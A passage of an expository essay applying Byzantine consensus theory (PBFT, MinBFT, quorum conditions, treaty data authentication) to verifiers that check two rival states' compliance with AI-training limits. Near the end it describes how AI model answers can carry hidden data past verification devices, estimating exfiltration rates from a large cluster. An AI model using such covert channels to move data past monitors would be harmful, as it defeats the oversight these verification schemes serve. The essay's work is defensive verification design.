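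If B's verifier and M are the faulty pair, the two correct verifiers both hold "violation", so validity requires that result. If A's verifier and N are the faulty pair, validity requires "compliant". In either case, the faulty pair can lie about its starting verdict and then follow the protocol. The messages are identical in both cases, so no rule can produce the right answer in both. Signatures don't help, because no verifier has misquoted another or sent conflicting statements.

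*All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to show that consensus needs at least 2f + 1 participants even with signatures and reliable deadlines. 2f + 1 participants are also enough. The verifiers take turns as commander, as before, but sign their messages, and then adopt the majority value in the resulting list. Whenever the f + 1 correct verifiers agree, they outvote the f faulty ones.

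Even with fewer than 2f + 1 verifiers, signatures let the correct participants agree on a list of what everyone submitted. Civit and colleagues note that this holds for any f smaller than n. But the verifiers cannot guarantee that a verdict based on that list will match the view the correct participants share.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) points out an exception. If all the inputs come from one source that signs them, consensus can survive any number of faulty participants, because none of them can invent an input. A and B might arrange this for a power meter that signs its readings. The verifiers could then agree on what the meter reported without an honest majority, but the meter's signature would not cover their own judgements about whether the reading shows forbidden training.

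### Is a missed deadline guilt or an outage?

All these savings depend on deadlines. Lamport and colleagues calculate how long a participant must wait. If the exchange starts at time T, a message takes at most μ to prepare and deliver, and correct clocks differ by at most τ, then a message with k signatures must arrive by T + k(μ + τ). If each message can take up to 24 hours and the clocks agree to within a minute, a verdict with two signatures is due within 48 hours and two minutes of the start. The SIFT designers had to keep clocks synchronized even when one was faulty, which is as hard as the Byzantine generals problem.

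Someone who did not take part cannot check afterwards whether a message met its deadline. According to Decentralized Thoughts, this is why the signed-message algorithm fails for offline readers once half or more of the participants may be faulty. Suppose A's and B's verifiers later showed a tribunal different sets of signed messages. The tribunal could check every signature, but it could not tell whether a message had arrived on Tuesday, in time to count, or on Thursday, too late.

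Blum, Katz and Loss (2019), in *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees*, warn that protocols designed for synchronous networks are generally insecure when messages arrive after the assumed time limit. Dwork and colleagues reject treating anyone who misses a deadline as faulty, because if the limit is too short, every participant could soon count as faulty, and the protocol guarantees nothing about what faulty participants decide.

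How to count silence would also be a political choice for A and B. If silence counts as "violation", anyone able to cut B's line can get B found in violation. If it counts as "compliant" or "no verdict", B can avoid a finding by unplugging its verifier for a day. A long deadline makes honest outages less likely to affect the verdict, but it also gives a guilty state more time before anyone acts.

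### Why one silent participant can prevent a decision

A and B could instead set no deadline. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can then guarantee a decision if even one participant might stop. The result holds even if nobody lies, every message eventually arrives unaltered, and the only possible fault is a single participant halting without notice, which the others cannot tell from slowness.

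The proof first shows that the starting verdicts do not always settle the outcome. Suppose three verifiers all start with "compliant", and we change their starting verdicts to "violation" one at a time. The result must be "compliant" at the beginning of this sequence and "violation" at the end. If every starting position had a fixed result, two neighbouring positions that differ in only one verifier's verdict would have opposite results. But if that verifier stops before it sends anything, the other two cannot tell the positions apart and must reach the same decision in both. So in at least one of them the result was not fixed and depended on the timing of messages.

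The second part shows that timing can keep the result open forever. Consider any message that is waiting for delivery. Fischer and colleagues prove that some order of events delivers it and still leaves both results possible. If there were no such order, there would be two situations, one step apart, in which delivering the message would settle the matter in opposite ways. There are two cases:

- **The step and the message involve different verifiers.** Their order makes no difference, so both orders lead to the same situation. It cannot have two opposite results.
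- **They involve the same verifier.** Suppose it goes silent at that moment. The others have to decide without it, and cannot know which event came first. They reach the same decision either way, which again contradicts the assumption.

Repeating this step for one message after another produces an endless exchange in which every message arrives but no participant decides. This can happen even if no participant fails, because the protocol has to allow for the possibility that one might.

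Fischer and colleagues called for more realistic assumptions about timing and less demanding requirements, such as a decision with probability 1, rather than concluding that consensus is hopeless in practice. Protocols that make random choices can meet that requirement. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) notes that they may still run forever in principle, but with probability zero. A and B could accept that possibility more easily than having to choose between convicting a silent state and excusing it.

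### Why unreliable timing brings back 3f + 1

Under partial synchrony, a protocol doesn't have to reach a decision until the network recovers, and the network then has to stay reliable only until the protocol finishes. Dwork and colleagues' protocol for signed messages decides within 4(n + 1) rounds of the network's recovery, or 20 rounds for four verifiers.

Their theorem that Byzantine faults still require 3f + 1 participants here came up earlier, along with an example in which N told A's and B's verifiers different things while the line between them was down. The proof shows that no cleverer protocol avoids that outcome. For three verifiers and one fault, it compares three situations:

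- **B's verifier has crashed.** A's verifier and N both hold "violation". They cannot wait for B's verifier, so they decide "violation" after some time.
- **A's verifier has crashed.** B's verifier and N both hold "compliant", and they decide "compliant" after some time.
- **N is faulty, and messages between A's and B's verifiers are late.** N behaves towards A's verifier as in the first situation and towards B's verifier as in the second.

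In the third situation, A's verifier sees exactly what it would see if B's verifier had crashed, so it decides "violation". B's verifier likewise decides "compliant". Both are correct, and their decisions conflict even though every signature is genuine.

For larger groups, the proof replaces each verifier with a set of up to f participants. Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine Agreement for n equals 3f* (2019) notes that the argument needs both a participant that equivocates and a delay between the others. Fewer participants are enough if deadlines are reliable or if the only faults are crashes. For crash faults, Dwork and colleagues give the number as 2f + 1.

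Loosening the requirements for an acceptable verdict does not lower the number either. *On the Validity of Consensus*, a 2023 paper, proves that with 3f or fewer participants and partial synchrony, consensus is possible only for trivial forms of validity, in which the same decision is acceptable in every case. For example, three verifiers could agree always to record "no verdict", but they could do that without exchanging any messages.

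### How PBFT works with 3f + 1 participants

Castro and Liskov's Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, or PBFT, showed that a protocol for this setting could be fast. They used it to run a networked file system that was only 3% slower than a standard version that kept no copies on other machines. PBFT keeps the same numbered list of operations on every participant. For the verifiers, an operation might be "enter this signed verdict in the case file".

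One participant, the primary, proposes what comes next. With four verifiers and N as primary, the protocol runs as follows:

1. **Pre-prepare.** N gives the operation the next free number and sends the proposal to the others.
2. **Prepare.** Each of the others tells everyone that it has received this proposal under this number. A verifier is "prepared" once it knows that three of the four, counting itself and N, support the same proposal.
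3. **Commit.** Each prepared verifier announces this to everyone. A verifier that has three matching announcements, including its own, carries out the operation.

Any two sets of three share at least one correct verifier, so two different proposals cannot both pass the prepare step under the same number and primary. The commit step protects the decision if the primary changes, because at least two correct verifiers hold proof that the group prepared an operation before anyone carries it out.

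If N stalls, the others' timers run out and they move to the next primary. Each sends the new primary a signed report of what it had prepared. The new primary needs three of these reports to continue, and any completed operation will appear in at least one report from a correct verifier. The new primary must carry that operation over under its old number, and the others check that it does.

The timers affect only how soon the group changes primary. A deadline that is too short wastes time but cannot cause conflicting decisions, and the group waits longer before each further change. Under PBFT, the group therefore doesn't have to decide whether N's silence was sabotage or a power cut. N loses its turn as primary but remains a member. But the group may make no progress while the network is unreliable, as the result of Fischer and colleagues implies.

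An outsider, such as a tribunal, can accept an outcome once f + 1 participants report it, because at least one of them must be correct. With four verifiers, two matching reports are enough, and the tribunal does not need to know when any message arrived.

### Can hardware prevent equivocation?

Under partial synchrony, tolerating f Byzantine faults requires f more verifiers than tolerating f crash faults, because a Byzantine verifier can support two conflicting decisions. If each verifier contained a small device that prevented this, the group would not need the extra f, even if an adversary controlled everything else in a faulty verifier.

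*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) proposed a device of this kind. The verifier can add entries to the device's log but cannot change existing ones. The device signs a statement of what each position in the log contains, and the other verifiers ignore any message without such a statement. B's verifier could then write "violation" or "compliant" at position 12, but could not show A one and N the other.

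A trusted counter achieves much the same with less. Before the verifier sends a message, the device adds one to its count and signs the message together with the new number. It never gives two messages the same number. Recipients handle each sender's messages in numerical order and wait if one is missing, so if B's verifier sends message 12 to A but hides it from N, N will notice the gap.

MinBFT, a protocol from 2013, uses such counters to run with 2f + 1 participants. The primary sends a numbered proposal, the others send numbered statements of support, and f + 1 supporters are enough for a decision. Any two sets of f + 1 participants share at least one member, since 2(f + 1) − (2f + 1) = 1. PBFT needs the overlap to include a correct participant, but in MinBFT the shared member may be faulty, because its counter prevents it from supporting two different proposals for the same position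 in the sequence. MinBFT also needs one fewer exchange of messages than PBFT.

The device does not prevent false verdicts. B's verifier can still report "compliant" after seeing clear evidence of a violation, as long as it sends everyone the same report.

In *Dissecting BFT Consensus* (2023), Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues criticised this saving and recommended keeping 3f + 1 participants even with trusted devices. One objection is that if f + 1 participants make a decision and f of them are faulty, only one correct participant may know about it, so an outsider may not receive enough matching reports to confirm it. Suppose A's and B's verifiers close a case while N is offline, and B's verifier then stops answering. A tribunal that requires two matching reports would receive only A's. In PBFT, at least f + 1 correct participants support every decision, so enough reports eventually arrive. The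 objection is weaker if the tribunal also accepts copies of signed messages, because A could produce the statement of support that B's verifier had sent.

A second objection is that the protocols break if a device can return to an earlier state, since it may then use the same counter value twice. This matters more to rival states, which have to consider that a device's owner might reset it deliberately. The third objection, that counters force participants to process operations one after another, would hardly matter to verifiers that issue a few verdicts a month.

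### Who has physical custody?

Protocols such as MinBFT assume that B cannot tamper with the trusted device inside its own verifier. But the verifier would normally be in a building that B controls, and research from 2025 and 2026 found that people with physical access to a machine could defeat the protections of widely used trusted hardware.

If B defeated its device, B's verifier could equivocate again, and A might have no way of knowing. A group that had relied on the devices when choosing its size would then tolerate fewer Byzantine faults than it had planned for. On an unreliable network without the devices' protection, three verifiers tolerate no Byzantine faults instead of one, and five tolerate one instead of two.

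A and B could put every verifier in a building that both states guard, so that neither has private access. They would then depend on the guards and on whoever made the devices. They could also install the devices but keep 3f + 1 verifiers. Four verifiers would still tolerate one faulty member even if its device failed. The devices would add protection but would not reduce the number of verifiers the states have to find.

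### How many participants each assumption requires

In the table, "consensus" means that if all correct participants hold the same verdict, that verdict must be the outcome. "Broadcast" means only that all correct participants record the same statement from one sender, and record it accurately if the sender is correct. The protocols are deterministic unless a row mentions random choices.

| Timing | Faults and safeguards | Task | Required n | f = 1 | f = 2 |
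|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable deadlines | Byzantine, no signatures | Broadcast or consensus | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Reliable deadlines | Byzantine, signatures | Broadcast | f + 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Reliable deadlines | Byzantine, signatures | Consensus | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Deadlines hold only eventually | Crash only | Consensus | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Deadlines hold only eventually | Byzantine, with or without signatures | Consensus | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |
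| Deadlines hold only eventually | Byzantine, trusted devices that prevent equivocation | Consensus | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| No deadlines | Crash or Byzantine | Consensus with a guaranteed decision | No number is enough | None | None |
| No deadlines | Byzantine, random choices allowed | Consensus with probability 1 | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |

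## What can two or three verifiers settle between two rival states?

A and B could rely on their own two verifiers instead of searching for neutral ones. Lamport and colleagues mention groups this small only in passing. In a footnote to their impossibility proof, they call the problem "trivial for two generals", and in a remark on signed messages, they call it "vacuous" for fewer than f + 2 generals when f are traitors. In both cases, there are no two loyal lieutenants who could disagree.

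The agreement property of Byzantine consensus is little help to two rival states because it covers only correct participants. If B's verifier hides a violation that A's verifier correctly reports, A's is the only correct verifier, so the property holds even though the two reports differ. It would also hold if A's verifier had invented the violation and B's had correctly reported none. A's government can therefore believe that every correct verifier found a violation, while B's government believes that every correct verifier found none. The states want a single verdict that both governments accept, whichever verifier was at fault.

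Two verifiers cannot reach consensus on such a verdict if either of them may be faulty, because consensus with f faulty participants needs at least 2f + 1 participants in total, even with signatures and reliable deadlines. If their verdicts differ, neither can tell whether the other is lying or has honestly weighed the evidence differently.

### Noticing a fault and outvoting it

Two verifiers can still show that something has gone wrong. How much more a small group can do depends partly on whether both states trust someone outside the group to count the verdicts.

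We assume for now that correct verifiers return the same verdict on the same evidence. Lamport and colleagues make this assumption when computers vote on a result, and warn that it holds only if all the computers use the same input.

If up to f verifiers may be faulty, detecting a fault takes f + 1 verifiers. With only f, all of them might report the same false verdict, and the states would see no disagreement. One more verifier guarantees that at least one is correct and will contradict a false verdict, but the states still cannot tell from the disagreement which report is false. A faulty verifier might also send nothing, so the states would have to treat a missing report as a warning too.

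If both states trust a reader to collect the reports and announce the result, it takes 2f + 1 verifiers to outvote f faulty ones. Lamport and colleagues allow for this arrangement, noting that the users of a system can do the voting themselves. With only 2f verifiers, the f faulty ones could tie with the f correct ones. With 2f + 1, at least f + 1 are correct, so the reader can announce a verdict once f + 1 verifiers have reported it, a number the faulty ones cannot reach alone. The reader only has to count honestly and give everyone the same answer, which requires no deadline and no knowledge of AI.

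Without such a reader, each government has to count the verdicts itself. This works if all correct verifiers return the same verdict, because both governments then find the same majority. But if A's and B's verifiers honestly disagree, a faulty N can tell each government that it supports that government's own verifier, and the two will count opposite majorities. Preventing this requires 3f + 1 members under the usual assumptions, or 2f + 1 if all messages are signed and all deadlines hold.

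The table shows the largest number of faulty verifiers a group can tolerate in each task. The last column uses the 3f + 1 rule.

| Verifiers | Noticing a fault | Outvoting it before a trusted reader | Agreeing without a trusted reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

If A and B can find a reader they both trust, adding a fourth verifier does not let them tolerate more faults. Without such a reader, three verifiers cannot guarantee a common verdict, and five tolerate no more faults than four.

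### Should one report of a violation be enough?

With two verifiers, A and B could agree in advance on a rule for combining the reports. An "either" rule counts a violation as found if at least one verifier reports it, while a "both" rule requires both to report it. Governments that hold the same pair of reports will then reach the same result. But neither rule guarantees validity, because a faulty verifier can sometimes override the correct one.

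Even honest verifiers make mistakes. Suppose each one misses 10% of real violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of compliant cases, and that their errors are independent. The either rule misses a violation only if both verifiers miss it, so it misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of violations. It avoids a false alarm only if both correctly report "compliant", so its false alarm rate is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. The both rule misses a violation if either verifier does, so it misses 1 − 0.9² = 19% of violations. It raises a false alarm only if both verifiers do, so its false alarm rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%.

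Even a two per cent false-alarm rate matters a great deal if violations are rare. Suppose the verifiers check each of 100 clusters monthly for ten months, and 10 of the 1,000 cases are real violations. On average, the either rule would catch 9.9 of the 10 but also produce about 20 false findings, so two out of three findings would be wrong. The both rule would catch about 8 and produce one false finding in every ten such periods.

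The states could attach different consequences to the two rules. One report might be enough to send inspectors, while a penalty would require both. Harack and colleagues ask a similar question about whether people should take part in every check or only when automated systems give ambiguous signals.

All these figures depend on the errors being independent. If both verifiers always failed on the same cases, they would miss 10% of violations and raise false alarms in 1% of innocent cases, whichever rule was used, just as one verifier would. Even partial overlap raises the miss rate considerably. Suppose 5% of violations are undetectable to both verifiers, and each still misses 10% overall. The either rule would then miss about 5.3% of violations instead of 1%. An undeclared data centre that neither state has found would be one such undetectable violation. Baker and colleagues argue more generally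 that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part.

Drawing evidence from separate equipment can reduce the overlap. Harack and colleagues suggest running two systems in parallel, one based on security features inside AI chips and the other on hardware that monitors the network. Each would have its own root of trust, the component, often a secret key, on which all its other guarantees depend. They also propose monitoring power use, heat, sound and vibration. A cheat would then have to falsify every stream of data at once, because any one of them could expose the tampering.

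This is the either rule applied to sensors, and it increases false alarms in the same way. If ten independent streams each raise a false alarm in 1% of innocent cases, at least one will do so in nearly 10% of them.

### What one dishonest verifier can do

Under the either rule, A's verifier can fabricate a finding against B, and B's verifier cannot prevent it, however good its evidence. Under the both rule, B's verifier can block every finding against B by always reporting "compliant".

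Each rule limits the harm from one kind of lie. Under the either rule, if B's verifier always denies violations, A's verifier can still report them, so the states miss only the 10% that A's verifier misses. Under the both rule, if A's verifier always accuses B, a false finding occurs only if B's verifier also makes a mistake, which happens 1% of the time.

The state being examined has reason to want the "both" rule, and the state examining it has reason to want the "either" rule. Under a reciprocal agreement, A and B would each play both roles, so each would have to accept the risk of false accusations or the risk that its rival could veto any finding.

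The both rule also lets B carry on while the verifiers disagree. Harack and colleagues describe a mechanism that would reverse this default. Hardware in the data centre would encrypt a newly trained model with one key from each state, and B could not use the model until the checks were complete and A released its key. A could withhold its key if the results were inconsistent. B would have a strong incentive to answer questions, because it would already have paid to train the model. But A could also delay a lawful model, so the power to block would move from B, the accused state, to A, its accuser.

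### Why a third verifier becomes the deciding vote

Suppose A and B add N, a neutral verifier with the same error rates, and accept whatever verdict at least two of the three report to a trusted reader. If all three are honest and their errors are independent, the group misses a violation only when two or all three verifiers miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. The same calculation for false alarms gives about 0.03%. Both rates are far lower than a single verifier's.

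Each cell in the table below shows the share of real violations missed, then the share of innocent cases that lead to a finding.

| Rule | All honest | One always reports "violation" | One always reports "compliant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 1% / 2% | 0% / 100% | 10% / 1% |
| Both of two | 19% / 0.01% | 10% / 1% | 100% / 0% |
| Two of three | 2.8% / 0.03% | 1% / 2% | 19% / 0.01% |

With three verifiers, finding a violation takes two votes, so one liar can no longer dictate the result. It can still choose whether the finding needs a vote from one honest verifier or from both. If the liar always reports "violation", a matching report from either honest verifier is enough. If it always reports "compliant", both honest verifiers must report a violation.

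This protection assumes only one dishonest verifier. If A's verifier always accuses B and B's always denies the accusation, the two cancel out and N's verdict always decides the outcome. The group then makes the same mistakes as N.

N also decides the result when the other two verifiers are usually honest but disagree. One of them must be wrong, because the cluster either broke the rule or did not. Three verifiers can outvote only one fault, so if N is wrong too, the false verdict wins by two votes to one.

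Adding N therefore shifts the dispute to who controls N. A needs N's vote as well as its own verifier's to fabricate a finding, and B needs N's vote to escape one. Neither state gains as much from tampering with its rival's verifier, which sits in the rival's territory and under its guard. The states could spread this risk across several neutral verifiers, but they would have to find more that both accept.

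N has the same influence over estimates of quantities. If the verifiers report how much computing a cluster used, the trusted reader can take the median of the three figures. If only one verifier lies, the median falls within the range of the two honest estimates, however extreme the false figure is. But if A's verifier exaggerates and B's understates, the median is N's figure, which N could set anywhere between the other two.

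### How two distrustful states can share one sensor

Two states can do much better if they need to agree only on what a sensor recorded. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this problem for nearly two decades. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) presents the result as a complete technical solution.

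The problem arose from proposals to verify a ban on nuclear tests. One state, the monitor, would rely on data from a sensor on the territory of the other, the host. The monitor worries that the host will alter the data before it leaves the country, while the host worries that the monitor's equipment will send out other information along with the readings. A third party, such as an arbiter, needs to know that neither state invented the record.

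Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how encryption can prove where a message came from without keeping it secret from the host. The sending equipment adds something the monitor expects, such as 16 zeros at the end of a 48-bit reading, and encrypts the whole message. Someone without the key who sends random data has 1 chance in 65,536 of producing a message that decrypts to the right ending.

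The host wants to read each message before forwarding it. If the same key both encrypts and decrypts, the host cannot have it in advance, because it could then forge readings. It would have to forward each message unread and receive the key afterwards. With separate keys for encryption and decryption, the host can hold the decryption key from the start and check that each message contains only the agreed reading, without being able to forge one.

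The monitor can still cheat. Since the encryption key belongs to the monitor's side, the monitor could encrypt an invented reading and present it as evidence. A guilty host could also claim that a genuine reading was forged, and an arbiter could not tell which of them was lying.

The 1988 solution links two or more private authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. For A, B and a power meter at B's cluster, a simple version using digital signatures would work as follows:

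1. The meter produces a reading with the name of the cluster and the time.
2. A's device signs the reading.
3. B's device checks that the message contains nothing else, then signs both the reading and A's signature.
4. The states, and any third party, accept the record only if both signatures are valid.

A cannot invent a reading and B cannot alter one, because each lacks the other's secret key. Neither state has to trust the other's device, because even a corrupt device belonging to one state could not produce the other state's signature.

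According to Simmons's abstract, no party has to keep any of the data secret from another, and nobody can produce an undetectable forgery unless all the parties conspire. No party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence that the data are authentic, and arbiters have logical grounds for accepting the data. If a neutral party added a third channel, even A and B together could not forge a record.

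This is consistent with the result that two verifiers cannot reach consensus when one may be faulty, because A's and B's devices certify a single reading from a single source rather than combining two separate judgements. As under the both rule, one party cannot fabricate a record but can prevent one, in this case by refusing to sign. B could also prevent a reading from being taken by cutting the meter's power, and an authentication scheme cannot remedy that.

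### What if the sensor is wrong?

Simmons assumes that a suitable system for collecting data exists and that cheating is possible only by manipulating the data, for example by forging, changing or resending them. The sensor itself therefore has to be reliable. If B powered a hidden training run through a cable that the meter did not measure, both devices would sign accurate readings that omitted the run's power use.

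The scheme also settles only disputes about the data. Two states could accept the same seismic record and still disagree about whether it showed an earthquake or a nuclear test.

In arms-control practice, both sides check the equipment. According to slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the host certifies it, to be sure that it will not reveal secrets, and the monitor authenticates it, to be able to believe its output. The host requires total confidence and the monitor "appropriate" confidence, but either has a veto.

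The network that detects nuclear tests combines digital signatures with checks on the sensors. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, another Sandia paper, recommends public-key authentication at all critical stations. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes additional safeguards, such as locked vaults or buildings with switches that detect intruders. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background signal and compare its data with those from the rest of the network. If someone muffled a seismometer, its signatures would remain valid, but its readings might no longer fit those of other stations.

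A and B could compare the power meter with independent measurements of heat or network traffic. Lamport and colleagues similarly recommend that missile defence systems use several radars as well as several computing sites. They add that extra sensors are not enough, because the computers still have to use the same readings to produce the same output.

### Several devices on the same cable

Harack and colleagues describe a way to record a data centre's network traffic in which network hardware keeps a full copy for the Prover and sends the Verifier only cryptographic commitments to it. Both states would normally have to trust that hardware. If no single device can satisfy them both, Harack and colleagues suggest that two or more independently designed systems might make the same commitments, with only the Prover's system copying the traffic itself.

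Harack and colleagues extend the idea to three systems, supplied by the Verifier, the Prover and a credible third party. The systems could automatically alert everyone if the commitments did not match. They pose this as a question for future research and do not give a detailed design.

The idea suits a small group because the devices would not need judgement. If they apply the same function to the same data, they must produce the same fingerprint, so a mismatch proves that at least one device has failed or been rigged. For this to work, the devices would have to divide the traffic at the same points and use the same random numbers, if the commitments included any.

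Two devices would be enough to detect one fault, but each state could blame the other's device. With three, a trusted reader could identify the one that differed, provided the other two were working correctly. This would be useful even if nobody cheated. Cankaya and colleagues want their device to handle millions of packets (small units of network data) every second. At one million a second, a device that missed one packet in ten billion would cause about nine mismatches a day.

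In the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, optical splitters let two parties check each other. The Prover recomputes the fingerprints that the Verifier's processor produces and confirms that nothing else is leaving the processor. A component controlled by the Prover then sends the fingerprints on at regular intervals, so that the Verifier's processor cannot pass secret signals by varying their timing. A second splitter lets the Verifier confirm that this component has not changed the fingerprints. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends keeping such security-critical parts separate from the powerful hardware that repeats computations.

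The device also needs random numbers that neither side controls, to overwrite parts of each packet where the Prover might hide a message. Each side chooses a string of random bits and commits to it. Both then reveal their strings, and the device compares them bit by bit, recording 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The result is random even if only one side chose its bits randomly. A and B could use the same method to choose which cluster to inspect. The side that reveals its string second will know the result first and might refuse to continue, so A and B would need to agree in advance on what happens if it does.

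Even if three devices matched perfectly, they would establish only what had crossed the cable. AI models' answers can contain hidden data, because small variations in how chips calculate leave some freedom in the choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out about 40 megabits a second, even if the Verifier checked its answers by recomputing them, assuming that the cluster runs at full capacity and the cheat controls every answer. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take less than three days, and the devices would still agree on every fingerprint.

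## What if participants fail in blocs, and each state fears a different one?

The 3f + 1 rule assumes that any f participants might be faulty together, but never more than f. This assumption fits allied states badly. Suppose seven states each run a verifier. A leads a bloc of three, B has one ally, and the other two states, M and N, are neutral. A group of seven tolerates two faults. If A persuades its two allies to copy its verifier's reports, three verifiers are faulty and none of the protocol's guarantees hold. Tolerating three faults would take ten verifiers. Some of the group's tolerance is also wasted on unlikely pairs, such as B's verifier conspiring with one of A's allies.

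Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, replaced the limit on the number of faulty participants with a list of fail-prone sets. By assumption, the participants in a set may all be faulty at once, and the protocol has to work whenever all the faulty participants belong to one set on the list. The paper deals with data copied across many servers. An attacker may be able to capture several servers at once if they are close together or have the same administrator, and one break-in technique may work on every server with the same hardware and software.

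Hirt and Maurer independently had the same idea in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2000), which is about groups that compute a joint result from inputs they keep private. *MPC vs. SFE*, another paper on such computations, gives the general motive, which is that some coalitions are more likely than others and some participants are more likely to cheat.

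For the seven states, the list might have four sets: A's bloc, B's bloc, M alone and N alone.

### The condition that replaces 3f + 1

Under the Q3 condition, no three sets on the list may together include every participant. If P is the whole group, then F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ F₃ ≠ P for any F₁, F₂ and F₃ on the list.

The reason is again that any two quorums must share a correct member. With a list of fail-prone sets, each quorum is everyone outside one set, so the quorums that leave out F₁ and F₂ share everyone who is in neither. Those shared members might all be faulty if a third set, F₃, contains them, which happens exactly when F₁, F₂ and F₃ together cover the whole group.

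If the only assumption is that at most f participants fail, every set of f participants is on the list. Three such sets can cover any group of up to 3f participants but no more, so Q3 holds exactly when n is at least 3f + 1. The impossibility proof by Pease and colleagues also carries over, with three fail-prone sets as its three groups.

The seven states meet the condition, because any three of their four blocs leave out the fourth. They can tolerate three faulty verifiers out of seven, as long as all three belong to A's bloc. Malkhi and Reiter note that if only one bloc can fail at a time, a group needs at least four blocs, and the protocol can treat each bloc as a single participant. One verifier from each is enough, so A, B, M and N could reach agreement as an ordinary group of four. The allies' verifiers add no fault tolerance, nor would twenty more from the same blocs. If M and N might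 fail together, for instance because they run the same AI model, they count as one bloc, and agreement is no longer possible because the three remaining blocs cover everyone.

With a list, an outsider such as a tribunal needs matching reports from a group of participants that no single fail-prone set fully contains, rather than from any f + 1 participants. It could accept a verdict that M and N both report, or one that A and B both report. Three matching reports from A's bloc would not be enough.

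Signatures and reliable deadlines relax the condition, as they did for the count. *Secure Protocols with Asymmetric Trust* (Damgård, Desmedt and colleagues, 2007) summarises Hirt and Maurer's bounds for joint computation among participants who may cheat. If the participants have a common set of public keys, they need only Q2, which means that no two fail-prone sets together include everyone. If they have neither those keys nor a reliable broadcast channel, they need Q3. Hirt and Tschudi (2013) present the two conditions alongside the familiar limits of n/2 and n/3. Q2 is also the right condition for consensus on a verdict, because if two fail-prone sets together included everyone, either could be the lying half, as in the earlier example of four verifiers split two against two.

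Lists are harder to use in large groups. The number of possible sets doubles with each new participant, and Hirt and Maurer showed that for some lists the length of every resilient protocol grows exponentially with the number of participants. Six verifiers have only 64 subsets, so this would not be a problem for A and B.

But engineers have little experience with such lists. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (2020) presents the first Byzantine consensus protocol to run on general lists, more than twenty years after the theory appeared. It quotes Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, warning that the academic habit of assuming independent failures "will come back to haunt you in real life".

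### How many neutral verifiers do two rivals need?

The next example applies the Q3 theorem to A and B, and its numbers do not come from the literature. The group consists of A's verifier, B's verifier and m neutral ones. Either rival's verifier may be faulty, together with up to k neutrals that the rival has bribed, hacked or coerced. Each fail-prone set therefore contains one rival's verifier and k neutrals. These sets do not cover the case where A and B cheat together.

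Three sets cover the most participants when one contains A, another contains B, and each contains k neutrals that the others don't. Together they cover both rivals and 3k neutrals, so a participant is left over only if m, the number of neutrals, is at least 3k + 1.

One neutral is therefore enough only if neither state can ever capture it. If each state might capture one neutral, they need four.

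Three neutrals, L, M and N, are too few when k = 1. B, L and M form a quorum because they are everyone except A and N, and A, L and N form another because they are everyone except B and M. The two quorums share only L. Suppose A has captured L, and messages between N and the other correct verifiers are late. A and L tell N that they support "violation", while L tells B and M that it supports "compliant". N then closes the case as a violation, and B and M close it as compliant. With a fourth neutral, the two quorums would share two neutrals, at most one of which could be faulty.

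| Neutrals a rival can capture (k) | Neutrals required | Total, with A and B | Total under a bare count, f = k + 1 | Neutrals required with signatures and reliable deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The list requires one fewer verifier than the count because it rules out some combinations, such as A and B cheating together. The last column uses Q2. Two sets can cover both rivals and 2k neutrals, so m must be at least 2k + 1.

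The neutrals could also decide without A and B. Under the ordinary rule, a group of 3k + 1 neutrals tolerates k faults, which is enough because at most k neutrals are faulty. A and B could accept a decision once k + 1 neutrals had reported it. The decision would stand even if both rivals' verifiers were faulty, so those verifiers add nothing to the fault tolerance. Each state could still use its own verifiers to check the neutrals' decision. If k = 0, the single neutral is an arbitrator.

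This depends on both rivals being able to capture the same number of neutrals. Suppose everyone accepted that A could capture two neutrals and B none. Q3 would then require five neutrals, while neutrals deciding alone would need seven to tolerate two faults. B's verifier now helps because it must be correct whenever two neutrals are faulty, since only A could have captured them. But A would probably refuse to sign an agreement that described it as the more dangerous state.

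### When each state keeps its own list

A shared list is awkward even when it treats the rivals equally, because A must accept a document that names its own verifier as a suspect in order to join. Damgård and colleagues give this as one reason to let participants keep separate lists, an arrangement they call asymmetric trust. Two participants may also hold opposite beliefs about whether a third can be corrupted.

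With separate lists, one correct participant may have allowed for the failures that occur while another has not. Cachin and Tackmann (2019), in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, call a correct participant "wise" if some set on its own list contains all the faulty participants, and "naïve" if no set does. A naïve participant follows the protocol but has misjudged which others could fail together, so protocols generally cannot guarantee it as much as they guarantee a wise one.

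Damgård and colleagues introduced the counterpart of Q3, the B3 condition. For every pair of participants, it requires that three sets never cover the whole group between them: any set F₁ from one participant's list, any set F₂ from the other's, and any set F₃ contained in some set on each list. If everyone has the same list, B3 becomes Q3.

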